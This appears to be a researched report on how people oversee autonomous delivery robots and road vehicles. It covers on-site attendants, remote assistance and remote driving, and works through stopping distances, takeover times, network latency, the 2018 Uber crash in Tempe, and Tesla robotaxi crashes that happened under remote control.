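# Human presence and remote operation in autonomous delivery: what each level of oversight can and cannot guarantee

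## Delivery robots and the forms of human oversight

In autonomous delivery, machines that steer themselves carry food, groceries and parcels, usually over the last few kilometres between a shop or depot and the customer. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), an interview study of how companies run delivery robots from a distance, cites estimates that this last stretch accounts for 28% to 50% of the total cost of delivery. The robot company Starship Technologies (2026) says its deliveries cost $3 to $4 less than those made by a human rider. Most of the appeal is in not paying a person to travel with each order. People still set the machines out in the morning, watch them on screens, respond when the software cannot proceed and fetch the ones that tip over. Services differ in how many people do this work, where those people are and how quickly they can act.

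### The machines

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries orders along sidewalks and crosswalks, at speeds from about walking to cycling pace. A road delivery vehicle is a driverless car, van, truck or purpose-built pod that carries goods in traffic. Both run on driving software, an on-board system that detects the surroundings, plans a path and steers without a human. The software uses cameras and satellite positioning, often with radar, sonar or lidar (laser ranging). Some sidewalk robots also have a microphone and speaker so that a remote operator can talk to people nearby.

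Ko (2026) reported in August, in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, that the newest version of Dilly, the robot of the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, weighs just under 100 kg and can reach 15 km/h. The previous version was above 100 kg, the weight over which South Korea's certification standards limit robots to 10 km/h. Tying speed to weight makes physical sense because the energy a machine carries into a collision grows in proportion to its mass and with the square of its speed. The same robot therefore carries 2.25 times as much energy at 15 km/h as at 10. A 100 kg robot at 15 km/h has about 870 joules, while a three-tonne van at 40 km/h has more than 200 times that.

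Published fleet totals are hard to compare because companies count their robots differently. Starship reported more than 3,000 robots in eight countries in April 2026. In June, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would leave US university campuses and move over 1,200 of its robots to grocery delivery, so a large part of its fleet is moving from fairly closed grounds to open city streets. Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn't Want* (2026) reported that Serve Robotics, a US company that began inside Uber, had more than 2,000 robots in operation. Serve Robotics (2026) itself reports that it has deployed more than 2,000 since 2021, but that an average of 792, including indoor robots in hospitals, made deliveries on a given day in the second quarter of 2026. Coco Robotics, a Californian company, has built more than 1,000 robots, according to Musa's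 *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (2026), which the trade site Zag Daily labels as partner content. The size of Coco's new London fleet is undisclosed. Baemin is at an earlier stage. The head of its robotics laboratory, Kim Byoung-oh, told the Korean reporter Jeon (전, 2026) that the service should turn a profit once it can run 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide.

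Road delivery vehicles range from the compact pods of Nuro in the United States and of Neolix and Zelos in China to heavy trucks. Some have no place for a driver. In Germany, the Swedish company Einride and the supermarket chain Lidl have put a truck without a cab on public roads under a permit from the federal motor transport authority, according to Disrupts' *Einride and Lidl deploy first cab-less Level 4 truck on German roads*, which is based on the company's announcement. Such a design rules out oversight by a person in the driver's seat.

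### One delivery, and where people enter it

Practices vary, so the journey below combines those of several operators, starting before a customer places an order. Tyred, the British firm that Coco hired for its UK fleet, takes the robots to their zones each morning, swaps their batteries during the day and brings them back at night. Serve is combining staging, charging, maintenance and dispatch at a single depot in Miami. Errors at this stage can leave empty robots in people's way. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in Chicago rerouted at the same moment and clogged a sidewalk; the company blamed a deployment error, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

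A worker at the restaurant or shop loads the order. Serve has shown a countertop device that alerts restaurant staff when a robot is outside. The robot then sets off, controlled by its driving software. For most of the trip, the only human involvement is fleet monitoring, in which someone watches the status and video of many robots and decides which ones need help. The screens show information such as speed, location and battery charge.

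Suppose a delivery robot halts at a blocked sidewalk and a remote operator looks through its cameras. In the simplest form of remote assistance, the operator sends a "go" and the robot continues by itself. In other forms, the operator clicks on a destination or draws a path on a map. In each case, the operator answers a question or suggests a route while the driving software keeps control of the wheels.

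If that does not solve the problem, the operator may switch to remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers the robot and controls its speed in real time over a network. The controls can be a steering wheel and pedals, a keyboard or an ordinary game controller. Once the robot is past the obstacle, the software resumes driving.

Remote workers cannot fix some failures. A robot that has tipped over, run out of battery or lost its connection needs a field team, the staff who recover robots in person. *Navigating the Last Mile* found companies keeping a few of these staff on standby. Tyred plans to position its crews so that they respond fastest at lunch and dinner, when the robots are busiest.

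An on-site attendant would change this sequence, because the attendant is already there. An on-site attendant is anyone on board or walking with the machine who can stop it without relying on a network. An attendant in the driver's position is called a safety operator.

The customer is the last person involved in the delivery and typically unlocks the compartment with a phone. Dilly's customers have to come down to the ground floor, which deters some people from ordering. Nearly 60% of customers collect their goods within a minute, although Kim had expected the handover to be slow. If the lid sticks, a remote operator may step in again.

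The figures that companies give for autonomy can be unclear. Ko reports that 99% of Dilly's services have run without human intervention, while Kim, in an interview with Jeon the same month, said the robot does about 99% of its driving by itself. Ko's figure means that one delivery in a hundred needs a person. With an average run of 25 minutes, Kim's could mean 15 seconds of human help in every delivery, or longer episodes in a few. A company planning its staffing, or a regulator asking how often remote workers have to make decisions while a robot is on the street, would need to know which is meant. Neither figure covers the work of loading, charging and retrieving the robots.

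### Who is driving

The clearest way to distinguish these roles is by who does the driving. This distinction comes from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Driving here means steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment, as well as watching the road and responding to it. A remote driver does any of this from a distance in real time. A person giving remote assistance supplies information or advice that the software uses to continue the trip, while the software still does the driving.

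J3016 also defines levels of automation, from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5. For oversight, the most important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe condition even if nobody responds, but only in the places and conditions it was designed for. Level 5 removes those limits.

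A level therefore describes what the software can do alone, not how many people are watching. Starship says its robots operate "at Level 4 without active human supervision", but it could still have many operators answering the robots' calls for help. J3016 was also written for motor vehicles on roads, so a sidewalk robot company that uses its levels is applying them to machines the standard wasn't written for.

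In this report, "teleoperation" covers both remote driving and remote assistance. *Navigating the Last Mile* also uses the term broadly, but one industry professional in the study used it only for remote driving, which they reserved for extreme cases. A "teleoperated" fleet could therefore be one where people steer every robot all day, or one where someone occasionally presses a button. The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance is also not perfectly sharp. The study counts a remote "stop" command as assistance, although a person who brakes a moving vehicle in real time is doing part of the driving.

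The term "human in the loop" is looser still. It can describe an attendant with a hand on the stop button, an operator who must approve each road crossing, or a supervisor glancing over a wall of video. Here, a human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must be present, watch, approve or take control, either throughout a trip or at set points in it. These duties are very different, and statutes distinguish between them in different ways. To understand a particular arrangement, one has to know what the person can do to the machine and what the machine does if the person fails to respond.

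### The safe stop

In almost every design, the answer to that last question is that the machine stops. In a safe stop, the machine halts or pulls over by itself when it cannot continue. The term in standards for the result is a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on.

All remote oversight depends on the robot's ability to stop safely by itself, partly because connections fail. Serve's system combines cellular, Wi-Fi and satellite links to keep its robots in touch with their operators, according to Scott's (2026) stock-market report for the *Foreign Policy Journal*, probably because no single network is dependable everywhere. A remote driver who loses the connection can no longer brake, so the robot must brake by itself. Remote assistance needs the safe stop even when the network works perfectly, because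 the robot has to wait somewhere while a person assesses the scene and replies. It may have to wait far longer for a field team to arrive. If the safe stop fails, a remote worker cannot halt the robot by hand as an attendant beside it could.

A robot also has to stay in place after it stops. Earlier versions of Dilly engaged their brake with a loud clank at each stop, which Kim thought could startle pedestrians. The new version first holds itself still with its motor and applies the brake only when it needs to.

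The word "minimal" in the standard term matters because a stopped robot can still be a hazard. At 6 km/h, a robot crosses a road 7 m wide in a little over four seconds. If it stops halfway and waits 20 seconds for an operator, it spends nearly six times as long in the path of traffic. The signal may change while it waits, and the robot may sit too low for a driver behind another car to see. Road crossings are routine. Starship's totals of about 200 million crossings and 22 million kilometres work out to roughly nine crossings per kilometre.

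Hesitation at the kerb creates a related problem. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described robots that signal with lights before crossing, then take a few seconds to move. The driver, unable to make eye contact, gives up waiting and pulls out just as the robot sets off. The interviewee said this often leads to collisions, though the study does not report how many.

A van that brakes to a stop in its lane risks being hit from behind and can block an ambulance. A robot that stops across a narrow sidewalk can force a wheelchair user into the street. The best place to stop is often a few metres further on, at the far kerb or on the shoulder, but the vehicle can get there only if its software still works well enough to drive. If the sensors or steering fail, it may have to stop where it is.

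### How far a machine travels before it stops

Distance limits what any overseer can prevent. A machine that has to stop for an obstacle first covers some ground at full speed while someone or something reacts, and then more ground while it brakes:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The result is in metres when speed is in metres per second, delay in seconds and deceleration in metres per second squared. The braking term follows from constant deceleration. A machine at speed *v* that slows at rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2.

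With no human delay, a sidewalk robot travelling at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) and braking at 2 m/s² stops in 0.7 m, and a van travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and braking hard at 6 m/s² stops in 10.3 m. These speeds and braking rates are illustrative and don't come from any particular model. The table also includes a robot at Dilly's top speed of 15 km/h, with the same assumed braking as the slower robot.

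| Delay before braking | Robot, 6 km/h | Robot, 15 km/h | Van, 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 m | 4.3 m | 10.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | 6.4 m | 15.8 m |
| 1 s | 2.4 m | 8.5 m | 21.4 m |
| 2 s | 4.0 m | 12.7 m | 32.5 m |

Each second of delay adds 1.7 m for the slow robot and 11.1 m for the van. The top row slightly understates the distances, since software also takes a fraction of a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes.

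A remote operator's delay has two parts, latency and takeover time. Latency is the time between an event at the machine and the operator seeing it, plus the time before the operator's command takes effect. Takeover time is how long the operator needs to notice the event, understand it and begin to control the machine. An on-site attendant avoids the network latency but still has to notice and react. During a total delay of 0.93 seconds, the van travels as far as it would need to brake to a stop. If a child steps out 15 m ahead, the van can stop in time only if braking begins within about 0.4 seconds.

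## A person on board or walking alongside

An on-site attendant can stop a vehicle without a network connection, because a brake pedal or emergency stop button acts on the machine directly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes such controls in Uber's automated test cars. The operator could switch off the driving software at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. A delivery van with a driver's seat can have the same controls.

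### What an attendant can see, hear and move

A remote operator sees only what the camera picks up, and video from the Tempe crash gives an idea of how much a camera can miss. The pedestrian becomes visible about two seconds before impact. Investigators who returned to the road at the same hour could see considerably further than the recording suggested. A police officer driving the car towards the site at 5 mph spotted a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m) away. The officer was looking for someone, however, and a better camera would have narrowed the gap.

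An attendant can also turn to look behind the machine, hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, or notice that a wheel is scraping. A remote operator gets only part of this through a robot's microphone.

Physical help matters most after a safe stop. If a robot halts in the middle of a road 7 m wide, an attendant walking at 1.2 m/s can push it the remaining 3.5 m in about three seconds, provided the wheels turn freely with the motor off. Getting it up the kerb is harder, because lifting one end of a 100 kg robot means taking roughly half its weight, which is more than many people can manage safely. An attendant can also swap a battery or wipe mud off a sensor. One person can rarely push a loaded three-tonne van out of a traffic lane, so an attendant on a road delivery vehicle needs some way to drive it manually.

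### Where the attendant is

A safety operator in the driver's seat can brake or steer around a hazard. A monitor in the passenger seat may have a stop button but usually cannot steer, and some monitors can only speak up. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second person in the passenger seat to follow the car's path and note unusual events on a laptop while the safety operator watched the road.

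A walking attendant can stay within arm's reach of a robot at 6 km/h. At 15 km/h, the top speed of Baemin's newest robot, the attendant would have to run. The company can either slow the robot down or let it get ahead and give the attendant a handheld remote stop. The remote uses short-range radio instead of the mobile network, but the radio link can also fail.

Someone in a following car is further from the controls. At 40 km/h, a two-second gap puts them 22 m behind the delivery vehicle, which blocks part of their view of the road ahead. Without a remote stop, they can do little to prevent a collision. Like a field team that arrives within seconds, they can protect a stopped vehicle from traffic behind it or help at the scene.

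### Noticing, understanding and acting

Suppose a robot is approaching a driveway as a car reverses out. The attendant has to notice the car, judge whether the robot has detected it and is about to stop, and, if not, press the button. That judgment is the difficult part because the attendant, unlike someone driving a car, has to guess whether the machine is about to brake, and meanwhile it keeps moving. Stepping in early every time would be safer, but the robot would keep stopping for hazards it could have handled. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, which left them little time.

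Most research on this sequence measures takeover time in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. An earlier analysis it cites covered 520 takeover cases and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review's own average, for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, is 1.14 seconds.

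A few people take much longer than these averages to respond. Heavy traffic can also slow responses. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. The drivers in heavy traffic probably needed longer because they had more to understand before they could act safely. An attendant on a crowded sidewalk may face the same difficulty, although these experiments tested people in cars.

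By the stopping formula, a van travelling at 40 km/h needs 10.3 m to stop once braking begins. With the measured takeover time of 1.14 seconds, it covers another 12.7 m first, for a total of 23 m. With the measured time of 2.72 seconds, the total is 40.5 m. For a sidewalk robot at 6 km/h, the totals are 2.6 m and 5.2 m. With the same reaction time, an attendant can therefore prevent many more collisions with a slow robot than with a van.

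Even these distances may be too short, because they cover only the time until the driver's first input, when the brakes may hardly have begun to work. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens next, using 16,446 takeovers on real roads. The 364 drivers had cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after that point.

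The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Drivers also acted before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. But a company that logs only the moment of takeover will miss the most dangerous part of many interventions.

### When no alarm sounds

A takeover request alerts the attendant to a problem. In a silent failure, the software makes a mistake without issuing a warning, usually because it has not detected the problem. The attendant has to notice the failure as well as respond to it.

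Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) note in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that people in laboratories respond within about one or two seconds when a silent failure is serious and obvious. In their simulator experiment, the automation began to drift off course on a bend, sometimes sharply and sometimes gently, and drivers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Drivers responded more slowly and less predictably to gentle drifts, which leave more time before the car leaves the road but take longer to become noticeable. In some trials, drivers also had to listen for target letters, and this extra mental load affected their responses. The researchers' statistical model, built from these results, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

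Many drivers react late even when they have been told to expect trouble. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulator. In a silent failure, the software carries on as if the road were clear when, for example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Either the hazard or a clue to it was visible for at least eight seconds. Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the events, and when they did take over, they did so an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision point. They did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

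At 40 km/h, a van 1.1 seconds from a collision is about 12 m away and needs 10.3 m to stop, so the average driver in the experiment would barely have stopped in time. These drivers had also practised on a silent failure and then encountered six in a single session. An attendant on a delivery route may go weeks without encountering one, so the miss rate could well be higher at work.

### Attention during a long shift

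Watching for rare events is tiring, and people tend to get worse at it over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people in a simulated automated car to watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and found the task stressful. They spotted 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The engineering news site Electronics360 reported that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% in a 40-minute follow-up with 60 drivers.

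*Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, cites research in which most of the decline in attention happened in the first 15 minutes and performance then levelled off. The decline is more likely when events are rare and the task is undemanding, as they are for an attendant with a reliable robot. Swapping attendants every two hours may relieve fatigue, but on these figures most of the loss of attention would happen long before the first swap.

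The evidence is mixed. In *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study that recorded brain activity, response times to hazards did not change significantly over time overall, though they lengthened slightly under automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make people monitor something dull. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, reports similar lapses in realistic automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the job. A walking attendant moves about, talks to passers-by and handles the robot, which may help them stay alert. The experiments cited here tested seated drivers, so they cannot show whether it does.

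### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the modified Volvo at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras, so it is an unusually well-documented failure of on-site supervision, although it was not a delivery accident.

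| Time before impact | Driving software | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | The label changes to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
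| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency but holds off braking for a second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | The first alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | The operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The software had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

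Once the software detected the emergency, it waited one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. A person responding in 1.14 seconds, the average in real cars, would have had 0.06 seconds left to brake. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

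An operator watching the road could have braked without waiting for the software. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 243 feet (74 m) from the crash site and moving at about 20 m/s. It could brake at roughly 9 m/s² on that surface, so it needed 22 m to stop. The remaining 52 m gave an operator 2.6 seconds to respond. With a takeover time of 1.14 seconds, the car would have stopped 29 m short of the pedestrian. With the wider average of 2.72 seconds, it would have reached her path at about 25 km/h. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding.

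The operator was not paying attention. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB treated her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to a system because it seldom fails. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Her inattention went beyond the vigilance decrement, in which people try to watch but gradually get worse at it.

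The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and too little protection against complacency. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second person from its test cars, which allowed it to run more of them. The remaining operator then had to note unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

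### Training, second operators and attention cameras

Tempe is a fair example of what happens when a company manages on-site supervision badly, but training alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The operator knew what to do but was not watching the road. She had completed a three-week programme that covered vehicle handling and decisions in critical situations, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, some of them crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber banned phone use, and she had never been reprimanded.

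A second person can catch what the first one misses and makes it harder for either to watch television unnoticed. In a simulator study by Wang and colleagues, participants missed 14.5% of silent failures. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss only about 2%. In practice their misses would not be independent, because they sit in the same car in the same darkness, each may rely on the other, and a hazard hidden from one is usually hidden from the other. The NTSB still regarded the second operator as a useful safeguard, and Uber brought the role back when it resumed testing in December 2018.

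Uber also installed a camera that monitored the operator's gaze. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The chime could have interrupted many of the glances in Tempe, where the operator looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. There is some evidence that monitoring operators finds real problems, since Uber's infrequent checks before the crash had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. But a gaze camera cannot detect whether someone looking at the road has understood what is happening.

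The NTSB said only that the second operator and the attention camera "begin" to address the oversight failures. Uber's later record cannot show how much they helped, because the company had also improved the software and, at the time of the report, was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

Better displays may help attendants spot silent failures. Wang and colleagues projected boxes onto the windscreen around the objects that the software had detected, so drivers could see when it might have missed a pedestrian. Drivers who saw these boxes reported greater awareness of the situation than drivers with no display, and greater awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. However, the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Showing the car's planned path raised trust without significantly raising awareness, which could make complacency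 worse.

An independent automatic brake can compensate for some of the attendant's lapses. The Volvo in Tempe had one as standard, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the brake switched on and no response from the operator. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the brake might have performed worse on the road. Uber left the brake on when testing resumed.

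## Driving the vehicle from a distance

A remote driver sees the street after a delay, because the camera, mobile network and screen each take time to deliver the video. The driver's commands then take more time to reach the vehicle.

### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a van under remote control. The camera captures an image, and a computer on board compresses it because raw video is too bulky for a mobile network. The network carries the image to the control centre, where another computer decodes it and a screen displays it. Engineers call the time this takes glass-to-glass latency, after the glass of the lens and the screen. The driver then reacts, the network carries the command back, and motors in the van steer or apply the brakes.

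Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed both directions on a prototype car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the remote driver's steering wheel and on the car's own. They also placed a light in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the driver's screen. The median delay for the whole loop, leaving out the driver's reaction, was 516 milliseconds on a commercial 4G network and 498 on 5G. On 5G, the average delay broke down as follows:

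| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 ms |
| Preparing and compressing the video | 39 ms |
| Network, car to driver | 15 ms |
| Decoding the video | 11 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Total from camera to screen | 193 ms |
| Reading the driver's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms |
| Network, driver to car | 10 ms |
| Turning the car's steering | about 270 ms |
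| Total from driver's wheel to car's wheel | 306 ms |

The researchers estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting the other stages from the totals. These two stages account for nearly 400 of the 500 milliseconds, while the network accounts for about 25. A company with a similar vehicle would reduce the delay more with a faster camera and steering motor than with a faster network.

The car was stationary in a parking lot, which made the test easy for the mobile network but may have made it hard for the steering, because turning the tyres of a stationary car takes more force. The brakes could respond faster or slower than the steering. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) reports an earlier test with the same research car, which found an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen. The two results agree closely, which shows that the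 measurement is repeatable, but other vehicles may differ.

Some delivery robot companies have put their control centres in other countries to save money, but an interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* warned that latency grows with distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a control centre 8,000 km away adds at least 80 milliseconds to the round trip. That is much less than the 500 milliseconds in Luxembourg, but it would use more than half of a tight latency budget.

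Remote driving systems typically aim for a total delay of 100 to 150 milliseconds, according to Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*. Provost and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds, along with a study of multiplayer computer games in which performance began to suffer at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable above 500. The gaming limits are only a rough guide to driving a van. The Luxembourg prototype is slow by any of these standards.

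### What the delay costs in metres

A latency of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds adds 0.3 to 0.5 m to the stopping distance of a robot travelling at 6 km/h, and 2.2 to 3.3 m to that of a van at 40 km/h. A latency of 0.5 seconds adds 0.8 m and 5.6 m respectively. The table below adds these distances to the stopping distances for an on-site attendant, using the same braking rates as before and the takeover time of 1.14 seconds measured in real cars.

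| Who applies the brakes | Robot, 6 km/h | Van, 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| On-site attendant | 2.6 m | 23.0 m |
| Remote driver, 0.25 s latency | 3.0 m | 25.7 m |
| Remote driver, 0.5 s latency | 3.4 m | 28.5 m |

In every row, the person's reaction takes longer than the network and machinery. The remote rows are probably optimistic, though, because they are calculated as if someone looking at a screen notices a hazard as quickly as someone in the vehicle.

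Latency also makes steering harder. If a van at 40 km/h points 3 degrees away from the line of its lane, it drifts sideways at about 0.6 m per second. With half a second of latency, it drifts 0.3 m before the driver can see the effect of even an instant correction. A driver who sees no response may turn the wheel further, and then has to correct the other way when both commands take effect. An operator freeing a stuck robot can avoid this by moving it a little and waiting to see the result, but someone driving a van in moving traffic can't pause like that.

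### Variable delay and lost video

People can adapt to a short, constant delay by steering a little early, but an unpredictable delay is harder to allow for. If latency swings between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, a van moving at 40 km/h may travel anywhere from 2.2 to 6.7 m before the driver's command takes effect. Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which remote operators coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones.

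A video system can hide some of the variation in network delay by holding images in a buffer and showing them at an even pace, but every image then appears later. If data go missing, the system can ask the vehicle to send them again, but it then has to wait for another trip across the network. Forward error correction avoids this wait by sending extra data from the start, which the receiver can use to rebuild what it lost, but this uses more of the network's capacity.

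A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a blank screen because it may still show an empty road. During a one-second freeze, a van at 40 km/h travels 11 m that the driver never sees. With a clear warning that the picture is out of date, the driver would at least know to brake.

Sending the video by two routes reduces the risk. In Modena, Cauchi and colleagues drove a car at an average of 30 km/h while it sent the same video over both 5G and a short-range radio link to roadside receivers. The radio link was usually faster within range of a receiver, but it dropped out elsewhere, and 5G filled the gaps. The researchers counted a packet as received only if it arrived within 100 milliseconds, since late video is of little use to a driver. Few delivery routes have roadside receivers, and a second mobile network may be weak in the same narrow street as the first.

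Networks can also fail just when many robots need help. Seven of the 15 industry professionals interviewed for *Navigating the Last Mile* named communication as a primary obstacle. One described several robots stopping at the same puddle. When their operators all open the cameras at once, the local network becomes congested and the video stutters, which makes remote driving impossible. Hiring more operators would not relieve the congestion.

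### When the link drops

If the connection fails completely, the machine has to make a safe stop by itself. An onboard timer usually triggers this stop when no valid command has arrived for a set period. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, a van at 40 km/h travels 3.3 m before it starts to brake, and 13.6 m in all. A shorter limit would reduce this distance but cause more needless stops during brief interruptions, each of which could lead to a rear-end collision. With the same limit, a sidewalk robot at 6 km/h would stop within 1.2 m, so its designers can set a longer limit.

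The video can also fail while the command link still works. The vehicle then keeps receiving valid commands from a driver who cannot see the road. It therefore needs to check both that commands are arriving and that its video is reaching the driver.

When a vehicle loses contact with its remote driver, stopping at once is often the most dependable option, even in the middle of the lane. The driving software may be able to choose a better place, but remote driving often begins because the software could not handle the scene, and it may be no better at finding a safe place to stop.

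### What remote drivers miss

Even with a perfect connection, a remote driver has to understand the scene from a screen. *Navigating the Last Mile* lists a narrow field of view and trouble judging size, distance and motion among the known difficulties. Remote drivers also cannot feel a wheel climbing a kerb or a vehicle starting to tip.

Remote operators also often join partway through a trip, and may have been driving a different robot a moment earlier. They may not know what an attendant who has walked with the robot for ten minutes knows, such as that a cyclist is behind it or that its left wheel has been slipping. One interviewee said that gaining control of a machine "doesn't mean I understand the situation". Another thought that a good driver with a well-designed interface could work for 12 hours, but that awkward controls and high latency would exhaust the same person after four. This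 is one practitioner's estimate, and research on vigilance suggests that attention can fade much sooner.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 occasions on public roads in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. It classified the errors by severity and recommended training aimed at the weaknesses it found. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how far the remote drivers had driven.

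*Learning from Disengagements* (2025), another analysis of safety drivers' interventions, argues that a company should limit remote driving to places and conditions that both the human driver and the equipment can handle. A street with good mobile coverage could still be unsuitable if parked cars leave too little room for someone judging the gaps on a screen.

### Tesla's remote-control crashes

Few public records exist of crashes by remotely driven delivery vehicles, so the best evidence comes from robotaxis. Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's reports describe five crashes between July 2025 and August 2026 in which a remote operator was controlling a robotaxi.

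| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Safety monitor on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph | Yes |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | Yes |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | Probably not |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Probably not |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph | Probably not |

In the first crash, the driving software did not proceed and the safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left across the street and drove over a kerb into the fence. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, condenses the federal narratives, including one that places a safety monitor in this car. An earlier list in Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* records a minor injury in a July collision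 with a fixed object, which appears to be the same crash.

In January, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over while the car was stopped and drove it straight ahead into a barricade, scraping the front-left fender and tyre, according to the federal filing's narrative as copied by the tracking site Platform Aeronaut in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026).

Two layers of human oversight therefore failed together in both crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitors were behind the wheel, but the federal narratives state only that they were present. A monitor in the passenger seat probably could not have steered. The January narrative describes no attempt by the monitor to stop the car.

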